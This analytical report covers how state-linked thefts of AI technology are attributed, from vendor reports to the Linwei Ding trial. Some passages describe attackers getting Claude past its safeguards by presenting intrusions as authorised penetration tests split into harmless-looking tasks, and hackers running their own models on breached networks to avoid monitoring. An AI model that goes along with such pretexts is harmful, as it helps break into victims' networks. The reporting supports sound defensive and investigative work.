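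Hackers also share access to victims' networks. In October 2025, the security firm Trend Micro described one Chinese-aligned group breaking into networks and then handing them over to another. In such a case, the first group leaves the evidence of how the hackers got in, and the second leaves the evidence of what they took.

AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision, weaken some of the clues about the people behind an intrusion. An agent can work without breaks and write a flawless email in the victim's language, so work patterns and language mistakes reveal less about the attackers. In July 2026, attackers used up to eight agents over four days to map 21 Taiwanese government systems and steal more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli firm Dream, which investigated, could not determine which AI model they had used. Lee argues that attacks through Chinese models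 are harder to trace than attacks through American ones, because the Chinese developers do not report criminal use of their products. The American developer Anthropic, by contrast, reported in November 2025 that a Chinese group had misused its service.

Hackers can avoid AI companies' monitoring by running a model themselves. Google's researchers found hackers linked to China installing models on cloud networks they had broken into, according to International Business Times' *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (2026). The model then runs on the victim's computers, and no AI company has a record of who used it.

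But automation also creates new evidence. In another case Google's researchers described, attackers planned and ran a campaign to collect passwords in under six hours, and kept a dashboard of more than 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and other secrets. Investigators can learn from such a dashboard what the thieves thought worth keeping. In the Taiwanese case, Dream could not identify the model but did identify the two open-source frameworks the attackers had combined. People still have to choose the targets and instruct the agents, so investigators who recover a prompt might learn the purpose of a theft more directly than they could from any malware.

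Prompts can also mislead investigators. The attackers in Taiwan got past the model's safeguards by describing their work as an "authorised penetration test", a legitimate check of a system's security. But i-Soon also called its hacking "penetration testing" in internal documents, years before anyone gave such work to an AI agent. An investigator who finds the phrase in a prompt may be reading a lie meant to fool the model, or just a contractor's usual name for the job.

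## What security firms publish and leave out

Victims and governments often keep quiet about break-ins, so much of what outsiders know about state hacking comes from threat intelligence vendors, companies that sell information about hacking groups and publish some of it. These companies investigate breaches for victims, and their software records logins, new programs and other activity on customers' machines. According to CrowdStrike's *2025 Threat Hunting Report* (2025), analysts at this American firm search such records across thousands of customers and were tracking more than 265 named groups and over 150 clusters of activity that the firm had not yet named. A vendor can publish its findings without asking an agency to declassify anything, but it also has to protect its clients and sell its products.

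### What vendors cannot see or choose not to publish

A vendor mostly sees attacks on organisations that use its products. *Tall Tales* (2026), a report by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, describes hackers who had been sending deceptive emails since April 2025 to journalists and to Uyghur, Tibetan, Taiwanese and Hong Kong activists. Proofpoint, an American email security firm, had documented the same servers and methods being used against other targets of interest to the Chinese government. Anyone who read only one account would have got the hackers' interests wrong.

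Careful vendors admit this limit. Proofpoint's *I’d come running back to EU again* reports that a Chinese-aligned group's European activity had fallen for a time "in our telemetry", meaning the data Proofpoint collects. The group may have been attacking organisations that buy their email security elsewhere just as often as before.

Vendors also keep some of what they see for paying customers. *A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2020) explains that vendors typically offer free public reports, fuller private reports for subscribers, and protection services at a much higher price. A theft from an AI developer could therefore appear in a report that banks and ministries read but the public never sees.

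When security firms do publish, they usually leave out the victim's name. In May 2024, Proofpoint reported that a Chinese-speaking group had sent malware to fewer than ten people connected to one "leading U.S.-based artificial intelligence organization", according to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024). Proofpoint did not name the organisation.

Free reports are also advertising. It is hard to measure how well a security product works, so a vendor shows its skill by analyzing an impressive attack. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, then a researcher at Kaspersky, called the intended result a "PR-coup" that attracts subscribers and earns the industry's respect. A report about a named foreign intelligence service is better advertising than one about an unknown thief with a stolen password.

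Security firms seldom accuse their own governments. CrowdStrike names each state-backed group after an animal or mythical creature that stands for a country, such as a panda for China or a bear for Russia. Its 2025 list covers 14 states, including South Korea, an American ally, but not the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand. CrowdStrike may be reluctant to name those five governments, or they may not hack its customers. Readers who want to know about American hacking have to rely more on Russian and Chinese firms, which have the opposite bias. If the NSA stole a model from a Chinese developer, a Chinese security firm would be the most likely to report it.

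### The study of 700 reports

Maschmeyer and colleagues tested whether commercial incentives distort the public record. They collected 700 public reports on targeted hacking from 2009 to 2018, 629 from vendors and 71 from independent research centres. They coded each report for the victims, the victims' locations, the government blamed, and how much attention it gave to civil society, such as activists, journalists and charities. They predicted that vendors would neglect civil society victims, concentrate on rich countries and mostly blame America's rivals.

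Of the 629 commercial reports, 82 (13 percent) mentioned a threat to civil society. Such threats were the main subject of 22 reports (about 4 percent), a secondary subject of 30, and a passing mention in 30. Only eight commercial reports tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets, although Citizen Lab had found servers for such spyware in 51 countries by 2018. Apart from three operations in Egypt, the commercial reports included no attacks on civil society in Africa or South America. The independent reports included twelve in Africa and six in Latin America.

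The commercial reports attributed 18 of the attacks on civil society to China, 11 to Russia, 6 to Iran and 5 to other states. China, Russia and Iran therefore accounted for 35 of the 40 attacks for which vendors named a government, a share Maschmeyer and colleagues give as 88 percent. Vendors named no government in about half of the 82 reports. In the independent reports, the same three countries accounted for 6 of 17 attributions, or 35 percent. The other countries named included Ethiopia, Mexico and Saudi Arabia.

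The researchers looked more closely at three hacking campaigns. Among 57 commercial reports on APT28, a group run by Russian military intelligence, 15 mentioned civil society and two made it a priority. Yet civil society made up 21 percent of the targets in one APT28 campaign and 36 percent in another. No vendor reported on a cheap campaign against Tibetan activists until the attacker became more sophisticated. Five commercial reports on a group called Tropic Trooper did not mention civil society, although one listed a web address containing "tibetnews" among its technical evidence.

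The "tibetnews" address is the best evidence that a vendor left out something it could see. The 13 percent figure is harder to interpret because nobody knows what share of all state hacking is aimed at civil society. The independent reports can't be used to estimate that share because they focus on civil society by design. Deibert also directs Citizen Lab, whose investigations were the starting point for all three case studies. Maschmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the independent sample is also biased and that their statistics cannot prove why vendors chose their cases.

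This neglect probably does not extend to the largest AI companies. The researchers argue that vendors favour attacks with a new technique, a prominent victim and a prominent attacker. A Chinese theft from OpenAI or Google could have all three, so a vendor would be eager to publish it if it could. But if the company had hired the vendor to investigate, it could forbid publication. When vendors publish nothing about a large AI company, the reason is therefore more likely to be confidentiality than lack of interest.

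The finding applies better to university laboratories, small start-ups and suppliers of training data, which may have little money for security. It also applies to ordinary methods. CrowdStrike found no malware in 81 percent of the intrusions it studied in the year to June 2025, and a vendor has little to publicize when a thief logs in with an engineer's password. Thefts by private competitors or friendly governments are probably under-reported too, which would make China's share of the published cases larger than its share of the actual ones.

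### Anthropic's report on an AI-run campaign

AI companies now publish their own threat intelligence. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the original account of the Claude Code intrusions that the company later mentioned to investors. Anthropic called the hackers GTG-1002. Their targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

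The attackers told Claude it was helping a legitimate security firm with defensive tests, and split the work into small tasks that looked harmless. Claude then scanned networks, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, it worked out the campaign's extent, banned accounts, and notified victims and authorities.

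Anthropic's announcement attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group "with high confidence", but neither it nor the 13-page report gave reasons for that judgment. Anthropic published no internet addresses, file hashes, account details or prompts, and it did not name any victims. It did describe the attack in detail, but most of the tools were open-source programs that any hacker could download, so the description does little to identify who used them.

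The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic's report for leaving out indicators of compromise, the technical traces that defenders use to search their own networks. He thought existing defences would probably detect the open-source tools anyway. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, gave the news site CyberScoop some of the missing reasons for the attribution. He said the group's servers and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, its targets suited the Ministry of State Security, and it kept office hours and paused for a Chinese holiday. The overlap could be strong evidence, but outsiders cannot check it without knowing which hackers or servers Anthropic compared. The hours and targets are weaker evidence, because a private contractor could have the same ones.

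Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, but did not explain how it measured work. Counting requests would skew the share towards the AI, since one human instruction can set off hundreds of automated steps. The announcement first said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic corrected the next day to thousands of requests in total, "often multiple per second". The mistake doesn't affect the attribution, but it is a reason to want the underlying data.

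Anthropic could see only what the attackers did through Claude. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret discovery, so a theft in the transcripts may not have happened. Anthropic also had mixed motives, because the report meant an embarrassing admission that attackers had got past its safeguards but also let it recommend AI for cyber defence, which it sells.

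OpenAI (2025) linked a group of ChatGPT accounts it banned in October 2025 to two clusters that Proofpoint and another firm, Volexity, had already described. Readers can therefore compare its report with what those firms published, which is impossible with GTG-1002. OpenAI also reported that one account's email address had apparently been used to send deceptive messages, and cited the users' use of Chinese and their interest in Taiwan's chip industry, American universities and critics of the Communist Party. It concluded only that the activity was "consistent with" work for Chinese intelligence.

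### Proofpoint and the false AI insiders

*Hallucinating Credibility* (Proofpoint, 2026) gives reasons for attributing a hacking campaign to a "China-aligned" group that Proofpoint calls TA419. The hackers posed as real experts and tried to steal the email logins of people who work on AI policy. In February 2026, one posed as a senior Anthropic employee and wrote to a think tank analyst, asking for comments on the military use of Claude. From July, they impersonated Lynne Parker, a former White House technology official, and an economist who had worked at the State Department. Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*, reports that they targeted fewer than ten people, inviting them to join a fictitious policy panel or help with a Senate report on export controls. Mascellino (2026), in *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy*,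 reports that the hackers wanted access to Microsoft 365 accounts.

Proofpoint based its attribution on the group's malware and servers, and on its choice of targets, which Proofpoint said matched the priorities of Chinese intelligence. If analysts use an interest in American AI policy to identify the hackers as Chinese, they can't then cite the same hackers as independent proof that China is interested in American AI policy. For that, the malware and servers would have to establish the Chinese link by themselves.

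Proofpoint would not name the targets, but Reuters found one, the former White House official Alex Engler, who said he had received such an email. His account shows that the campaign was real, but the recipient of a fake email usually can't tell who sent it. AsiaOne carried the Reuters story under the headline *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026), with "Chinese" in place of Proofpoint's term, "China-aligned".

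Proofpoint thought TA419 wanted to know how the US makes AI policy. The February email used an Anthropic employee's name, but there was no sign of a break-in at Anthropic. TA419 was not stealing AI technology in this campaign, so the case does not belong in a count of thefts from AI companies.

### What CrowdStrike's 58 percent counts

In June 2026, CrowdStrike announced that China-linked groups "drove more than 58%" of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against the technology sector. The press release for its *2026 Technology Threat Landscape Report* (2026) was headlined "China Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build". CrowdStrike also attributed 47 percent of state-sponsored interactive intrusions in the sector to Famous Chollima, a North Korean group whose members get remote jobs under false identities. An interactive intrusion is one in which a person operates inside the victim's network.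 The two shares add up to more than 100 percent, so they must be percentages of different totals.

TechInformed explains the discrepancy. CrowdStrike left Famous Chollima out of the 58 percent calculation because the group's many operations would have skewed the data. Among the remaining intrusions, China-linked groups accounted for 58.5 percent, North Korean groups 22 percent, Iranian groups 14.6 percent and Russian groups 4.9 percent. The smallest total that produces these percentages is 41 intrusions, 24 of them linked to China. The real total may be larger, but if it is 41, reclassifying one intrusion from China to another country would lower China's share by more than two percentage points.

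If "targeted" and "interactive" intrusions are the same kind of incident, we can put Famous Chollima back.

| Country linked to the hackers | Share without Famous Chollima | Smallest matching count | Share with Famous Chollima |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 58.5% | 24 | 31% |
| North Korea | 22% | 9 | 59% |
| Iran | 14.6% | 6 | 8% |
| Russia | 4.9% | 2 | 3% |

If Famous Chollima is included, North Korea's share is almost exactly the one CrowdStrike gave to China. Excluding the group is defensible in a study of espionage, because CrowdStrike thinks it mainly wants money. But the press release did not mention the exclusion, and a year earlier CrowdStrike had highlighted the group's infiltration of more than 320 companies. Criminals also carried out 65 percent of all interactive intrusions against technology firms, so on these figures China-linked groups carried out about 11 percent of the total.

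The numerator does not count thefts of AI. CrowdStrike's technology sector includes hardware, software, chip and IT consulting companies, and an intruder can get into one without taking anything. In its article on the report, CrowdStrike wrote that AI capabilities are "likely a high-value target", a much weaker claim than the headline. The article gives three examples of Chinese activity: attacks on Asian mail systems that might carry government messages, attempts to guess passwords at more than 340 organisations in various industries, and repeated break-ins at North American technology firms. It does not report a stolen model or training method in any of them.

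The denominator is also incomplete because it includes only intrusions that CrowdStrike observed and linked to a state. The four shares add up to 100 percent, so they exclude state hackers whose country CrowdStrike couldn't identify. The figure is decent evidence that China-linked groups were the most active state spies CrowdStrike saw in technology companies between April 2025 and March 2026, but it doesn't measure how often those groups stole AI.

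### Questions to ask of a vendor's report

- **What could the firm see?** An email security company can find deceptive emails, and an AI company can find misuse of its own model. Neither is likely to notice an engineer copying files onto a memory stick.
- **What counts as one case?** It might be an email, a guessed password, a break-in or a stolen file.
- **What did the firm leave out of a percentage?** The raw counts usually answer this faster than the text.
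- **Why does it blame a government?** If the main reason is the choice of targets, a private competitor may fit just as well.
- **What do "aligned", "nexus" and "sponsored" mean?** None of these words necessarily means that an official gave an order.
- **Can anyone else check it?** A second firm with its own data is useful corroboration, but one that repeats the first firm's findings is not.
- **Does the press release go further than the report?** If so, use the report's wording.
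- **Would the firm have published the same finding about a paying client, or about its own government?**

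## When an insider's theft can be called state espionage

An engineer who copies files from a work laptop doesn't need malware or a rented server, so most of the clues that connect an outside hacker to a government are missing. Investigators often know who took the files but still have to work out why, and whether anyone else was involved.

### Four explanations of the same theft

Suppose an engineer at an American AI company copies its chip designs and flies to Shanghai. A government may have ordered the theft. A buyer with links to a government, such as a state-owned company, may have asked for the designs. The engineer may have acted alone, hoping for one of the rewards the state offers to people who bring technology home. Or the motive may have been purely private, such as a new job or a start-up.

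Only the first of these is state direction. A state-owned buyer is harder to classify, because its managers may be passing on an official's order or may just want to beat a competitor.

| Evidence | Ordered by a state | Solicited by a state-linked buyer | Encouraged by state rewards | Purely private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An official asked for the material before the theft | Yes | Not necessarily | No | No |
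| A state-linked buyer asked before the theft | Possibly | Yes | No | No |
| Payment for the material | Usually | Usually | Later, as a grant or salary | From a private buyer, if at all |
| Covert contact with officials | Usually | Possibly | No | No |
| Delivery to a state body | Usually | Usually | Possibly | Only through a later sale |
| Talent plan application | Possibly | Possibly | Usually | Possibly |
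| Pitch quoting national policy | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
| State investor | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |

The best evidence is a request made before the theft, like the ones prosecutors produced at the 2021 trial of the Chinese intelligence officer Xu Yanjun. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* says that prosecutors usually prove an intent to benefit a foreign government through messages, payments or a documented relationship. Delivery doesn't show who first thought of stealing the material, because a thief can steal first and look for a government buyer afterwards, as the i-Soon case showed.

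The last three rows of the table do little to distinguish the explanations. Talent plans are Chinese government programmes that offer salaries, research money or laboratory space to people who bring expertise from abroad, and an engineer who has stolen nothing can apply to one. Founders everywhere tell investors that their product suits government policy. If 80 percent of honest founders and 90 percent of state-directed thieves made that pitch, finding it would raise the odds of state direction by only an eighth. State funds also invest widely in Chinese technology, so a state investor may not know where a start-up got its designs.

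### What Linwei Ding copied from Google

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, is the best test of these distinctions in AI because a court heard the evidence in detail. Google hired him in 2019 to work on software for its AI data centres. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded confidential material to a personal account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He copied text and screenshots into the Notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those.

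He took 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors treated 105 of the documents as trade secrets. Those 105 described Google's own AI chips, the machines built around them, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer.

The Wire China, a magazine that covers Chinese business, used messages shown at the trial to reconstruct what Ding was doing in the meantime. A recruiter had introduced him to six Chinese companies without much success. Early in May 2022, the recruiter arranged a video call with Yuan Ye, chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that had raised money from the payments company Ant Group. Ding uploaded his first 129 files that month. In June, Yuan offered him the job of chief technology officer at about $14,000 a month.

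In August, Yuan asked whether Ding knew Google's internal library and could tell Rongshu's software team about it. Ding replied that it would be better to talk once he was back in China. He added that the documents were confidential, but that a person's knowledge was not once they had left the job.

Yuan's question comes closer to a request from a buyer than any other message in the case. But Ding had already uploaded 55 of the 105 alleged trade secrets by the end of July, so the question cannot have prompted those thefts. Nothing at the trial connected Yuan to the government.

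After the release of ChatGPT, the two men drew up a plan to build a supercomputer for training language models. They pitched it to several venture capital firms in April 2023, but none invested. One wanted more technical detail. The prosecutor Molly Priedeman said Ding uploaded more Google documents when potential investors asked for such detail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). That is good evidence that his motive was to satisfy private investors.

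Ding left Rongshu at the end of April. He applied with his own company, Zhisuan, to MiraclePlus, a start-up programme run by a former Microsoft executive. The first mention of a state body comes in early November, when Ding wrote that Lingang, a state-owned group in Shanghai, would help invest 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in Zhisuan. The next day he visited a government-sponsored industrial zone in Chongqing. On 24 November, he presented Zhisuan on stage in Beijing and offered to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. His slides named a state-owned supercomputer maker and a ministry think tank as prospective customers. In December, he applied to a talent programme in Shanghai.

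Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks such cases, told The Wire China that Ding had behaved more blatantly than other suspects. This is weak evidence that an intelligence service was not running him, since a competent handler would be unlikely to let him draw attention to the theft.

The presentation was also how Google caught him. On 8 December, a Google investigator questioned Ding about 66 other files he had recently uploaded. Ding was in China, while an intern in California swiped his badge to make it look as though he was at work. Ding signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case. Three weeks later, somebody told Google about the presentation. The FBI searched Ding's house on 6 January 2024, a day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

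### What the espionage charge required

Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft. In February 2025, they replaced these with seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret. His lawyers asked the judge, Vince Chhabria, to dismiss the case, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft.

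In June 2025, Chhabria refused to dismiss the charges. According to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets*, he reasoned that the statute covers theft the defendant intended or knew would benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors therefore did not have to prove that the Chinese government was involved or that Ding had handed anything over. The benefit could be strategic or reputational.

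But Chhabria also required that the benefit go to the Chinese state, not just to China as a country or to Ding himself, and this limit later decided the case. He thought it "dubious" that Ding had wanted to benefit the state rather than profit from an opportunity it was offering. But a Zhisuan memo about selling to government agencies and public universities was enough to satisfy him at that stage.

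The memo was dated 14 December 2023, seven months after the last of the main uploads. The indictment's short passage on Ding's intent to benefit the Chinese state cites only documents from November or December 2023.

### Guilty in January, acquitted in August

After an eleven-day trial and about three hours of deliberation, the jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026. In the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official said that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government", though the jury had not had to decide whether he acted on the government's behalf.

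Ding's lawyers argued that the files were personal notes and not really secret, and that he had never used, transferred or sold them. Many were open to more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the files to anyone or opened them after uploading them. Prosecutors did say that a video he shared with MiraclePlus showed him explaining technology Google had built. The video may have given away some of what he knew, but the recipient was a private investor.

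In an order on 29 June, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), Chhabria found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had uploaded the files to benefit himself and Zhisuan. He found the espionage counts more difficult because a thief must have the criminal intent when committing the theft, and the uploads had ended months before the talks with state bodies.

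On 20 August, Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and let the theft convictions stand. *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (MLex, 2026) reports his finding that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give trade secrets to anyone in it. The judge found that the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had developed an intent "to make money off the Chinese government". *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction* (Miller, 2026) reports that Chhabria called it a rare case of a conviction without sufficient evidence on one element of the crime.

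### How good the government's argument was

The prosecutors' argument was stronger than the result suggests. People seldom write down a criminal intention, and juries often infer it from what someone did later. All twelve jurors had just done so here, and Chhabria had to decide whether any rational juror could. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* reports that the prosecutor Casey Boome thought it would be "remarkable" to rule that none could. Chhabria replied that the inference was "too great a leap".

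Prosecutors could also rely on Ding's knowledge instead of his intent. Anyone who sets out to sell AI supercomputers in China can expect state-owned companies and public universities to be among the customers. If Ding understood this in April 2023, prosecutors could argue he knew the theft would benefit those institutions, even if he cared only about getting rich.

This argument is strongest for the last uploads, which came about five months before the first state-related plans in evidence, and much weaker for the first ones. Ding had taken more than half of the alleged trade secrets by July 2022, when he was about to join a private start-up, and the supercomputer plan doesn't appear in the messages until February 2023. To cover the earlier uploads, Boome had to argue that Ding had planned to work with Chinese state bodies as far back as May 2022, and the evidence for that was thin.

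Prosecutors also argued that Ding committed theft in December 2023, when he downloaded the stolen files from his personal account to his own laptop. He was courting state customers by then, so the intent would have coincided with the act. Chhabria doubted that moving files Ding had already stolen could count as stealing them again, and he said prosecutors had not presented the download to the jury as a theft.

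That is an objection to how the law defines theft and how the prosecutors argued the case. It does not change the fact that in December Ding had Google's designs and wanted to sell a copy of its platform to state-owned companies. That fact matters to anyone studying where stolen AI technology ends up, even though it could not support the conviction.

The public evidence fits a private theft by someone who later sought state customers and a state reward. It includes no order or request from a state body, no payment for the files and no proven delivery. An acquittal does not rule these out, because it means only that the evidence at trial fell short. A phone call from an official in 2022 would not have appeared in Google's logs, though there is no particular reason to think anyone made one.

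Ding's clumsiness also helped his defence. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's phrase "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) concluded in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent. Ineptitude is weaker evidence about a state's role, since intelligence services recruit amateurs too.

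### The sentence, the appeals and the sanctions

On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Each theft count carried a maximum sentence of ten years. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026).

The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Because the jury convicted him before the judge acquitted him, an appeals court could restore the espionage verdicts without a new trial. Ding would then again stand convicted of economic espionage, without any new evidence about the Chinese government's role.

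In October, two months after the acquittal, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities connected with MiraclePlus. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), the notice from the US Treasury's sanctions office, shows that the measures freeze the funds' property and cut the funds off from transactions through American banks. The department did not need to show any link to a state, so the sanctions are not a finding that the judge was wrong about China. It accused Zhisuan of having "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" a significant theft of American trade secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

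The department's accusation also covered only theft on or after 5 January 2023, which leaves out everything Ding uploaded in 2022. The Wire China dates Zhisuan's incorporation to October 2023, after the main uploads had ended, so the company more plausibly benefited from the theft than carried it out. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets.

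### Liew, Pangang and the meaning of "foreign instrumentality"

The case of Walter Liew, a Californian engineer, has much of the evidence missing from Ding's. It concerned the American chemical company DuPont's process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, summarises the indictment. Chinese officials allegedly made the process a priority in the early 1990s and enlisted Liew to get it. He recruited DuPont employees, and between 1998 and 2011 he signed contracts worth about $28 million with companies in the state-owned Pangang Group. Pangang allegedly used the technology to design its own production lines.

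| Evidence | Liew | Ding |
|---|---|---|
| Request before the theft | Alleged, from Chinese officials | None known from a state body |
| Payment | Contracts worth about $28 million | None known for the files |
| Delivery | Alleged, to Pangang | None proved |
| State-owned customers | Pangang, from 1998 | Prospective ones, in late 2023 |

A jury convicted Liew in 2014, and the judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. According to Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Affirms First Federal Criminal Jury Conviction for Economic Espionage*, he also had to forfeit $28 million. The contracts are strong evidence that he sold to a state-owned buyer, but they don't show whether Chinese officials directed the theft or Pangang's managers wanted the process for their own business.

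A trial of Pangang might have helped to answer that. Prosecutors charged the group and three subsidiaries in 2012, the first such case against an enterprise owned by the Chinese government. The companies disputed for years whether they had been properly served, then claimed the immunity that foreign states have in American courts.

The immunity dispute depended on two definitions of "foreign instrumentality". The espionage statute defines it as any organisation "substantially owned, controlled, sponsored, commanded, managed, or dominated" by a foreign government. Courts have read the immunity statute more narrowly, to require that the state directly own a majority of the company. If a Chinese province owns a holding company that owns a pigment factory, the factory can be an instrumentality under the espionage statute because the province controls it, but it has no immunity because the province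 holds none of its shares directly. The Ninth Circuit ruled against Pangang on this point in 2021, and in 2025 it rejected a further claim to immunity under common law.

The trial began on 7 July 2026. Six days later, the Justice Department dropped all charges against the companies with prejudice, which means it can never bring them again. It gave no reason. Sidley points out how hard it is to prove decades-old conduct abroad. Outsiders cannot tell whether that was the reason, or whether there was a problem with a witness or the government wanted to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. A court has therefore convicted the seller of economic espionage, but no court has decided whether the buyer took part.

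A state-owned company can also be acquitted. In 2018, US prosecutors charged the state-owned chipmaker Fujian Jinhua and Taiwan's United Microelectronics over memory chip designs belonging to the American company Micron. United Microelectronics, which no government controlled, pleaded guilty to trade secret theft. After a trial without a jury, a judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua in 2024 in a one-page order that gave no substantive reasons, according to Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage*. Prosecutors have to prove that a company's managers knew they were dealing in stolen designs, even when a state owns the company.

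### Thefts that prosecutors and companies treat as private

The length of a prison sentence is a poor guide to a state's role. Chenguang Gong, an engineer in California, transferred more than 3,600 files from his employer, including technology for detecting missile launches. He had also applied to Chinese talent programmes. The Justice Department announced a 46-month sentence, nearly four times as long as Ding's, after Gong pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft.

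AI companies also accuse former staff of stealing for American competitors. In August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li. It alleged that he had sold about $7 million of his xAI shares, accepted a job at OpenAI, copied confidential files about the Grok model and tried to hide what he had done. xAI did not blame a government.

These allegations resemble much of what Ding did. In both cases, an engineer allegedly copied files while arranging to work elsewhere and tried to conceal it. The same pattern in a third case would be evidence of theft but very little evidence of a state's involvement, because a thief with no state backing would have good reason to act the same way. If Li's new job had been in Beijing, some people would probably have called the case espionage from the start.

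Chhabria raised a similar concern about the Ding prosecution in April 2025, when he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He still let the case go ahead, since bias in choosing whom to charge does not make a particular charge false. But such bias would leave thefts for Chinese companies over-represented among the cases that reach court.

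## What court records reveal and conceal

Linwei Ding's trial let outsiders read an accused thief's messages and see the limits of the prosecutors' evidence, which few other sources on espionage allow. But a court file contains only what the lawyers chose to submit and the judge let the public see, and some of its documents have been tested much more thoroughly than others.

### What each document is worth

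| Document | Who has tested it | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | A judge, who sees only an investigator's sworn statement | Probable cause to accuse somebody |
| Indictment | A grand jury, which hears only from prosecutors | Probable cause to accuse somebody |
| Plea agreement | The defendant, who admits certain facts | The admitted facts, which the two sides negotiated |
| Trial exhibit | The defence, which can dispute it in court | What a message, log or payment record contained |
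| Verdict and judgment | A jury or judge | That prosecutors proved every element of the crime |
| Post-trial order or appeal ruling | Judges who give written reasons | Which evidence supported the verdict and which did not |

An indictment can be very detailed even though no court has tested its claims. In one, the Justice Department accused a different Ding, Ding Xiaoyang, of being a Chinese intelligence officer in a conspiracy that hacked companies and universities and recruited linguists to interpret what it stole. China does not extradite its citizens, and American courts do not begin trials without the defendant, so a jury will probably never hear the case. Prosecutors have to share evidence with a defendant who appears in court, but if the defendant stays abroad, intelligence agencies reveal only what the indictment contains.

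Allegations in one case are sometimes tested indirectly at another defendant's trial. In 2018, the Justice Department alleged that state security officers from Jiangsu province had recruited two employees of a foreign company, and that the employees had infected its network with malware. Three years later, at the trial of another Jiangsu officer, Xu Yanjun, prosecutors produced a text message in which one of the accused employees wrote "The horse is planted", apparently referring to a Trojan horse, a type of malware.

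Prosecutors can prove economic espionage without showing that a state directed the theft, so even a guilty plea may leave the state's role unclear. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Sentenced for Economic Espionage and Theft of a Trade Secret*, one man admitted stealing his employer's source code to benefit China's health and family planning commission. His plea does not show that the commission asked for the code.

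### The trial of Xu Yanjun

The best public evidence of a state directing the theft of technology comes from Xu's trial in 2021. Xu was a deputy division director in the Jiangsu branch of the Ministry of State Security, responsible for obtaining foreign aviation technology. *United States v. Xu* (Davis, 2024), the appeals court opinion that upheld his conviction, describes his pursuit of GE Aviation's composite fan blades. In 2017, a man claiming to be a university official in Nanjing invited a GE engineer to give a talk. The engineer met Xu, who used a false name, and received $3,500. When the FBI confronted the engineer that November, he agreed to cooperate, and prosecutors agreed not to charge him.

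At the FBI's direction, the engineer told Xu that he feared losing his job and was collecting as much information as he could. He sent a design document that GE had altered to look useful without revealing anything. Xu responded with a list of "domestic requirements", asked for a directory of the files on the engineer's work laptop, and arranged to meet him in Europe. Belgian police arrested Xu in Brussels on 1 April 2018. He was carrying $7,000 in envelopes, blank memory cards and an empty hard drive.

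Much of the evidence came from Xu's iPhone backups. The New York Times' *The Daring Ruse That Exposed China’s Campaign to Steal American Secrets* (2023) explains that investigators got search warrants for two email addresses he had used and found that each was linked to an iCloud account. One account contained photographs of his pay stubs and national ID card, which identified him as an intelligence officer. He also kept a diary in his phone's calendar, where he complained that his boss had rejected a meal receipt.

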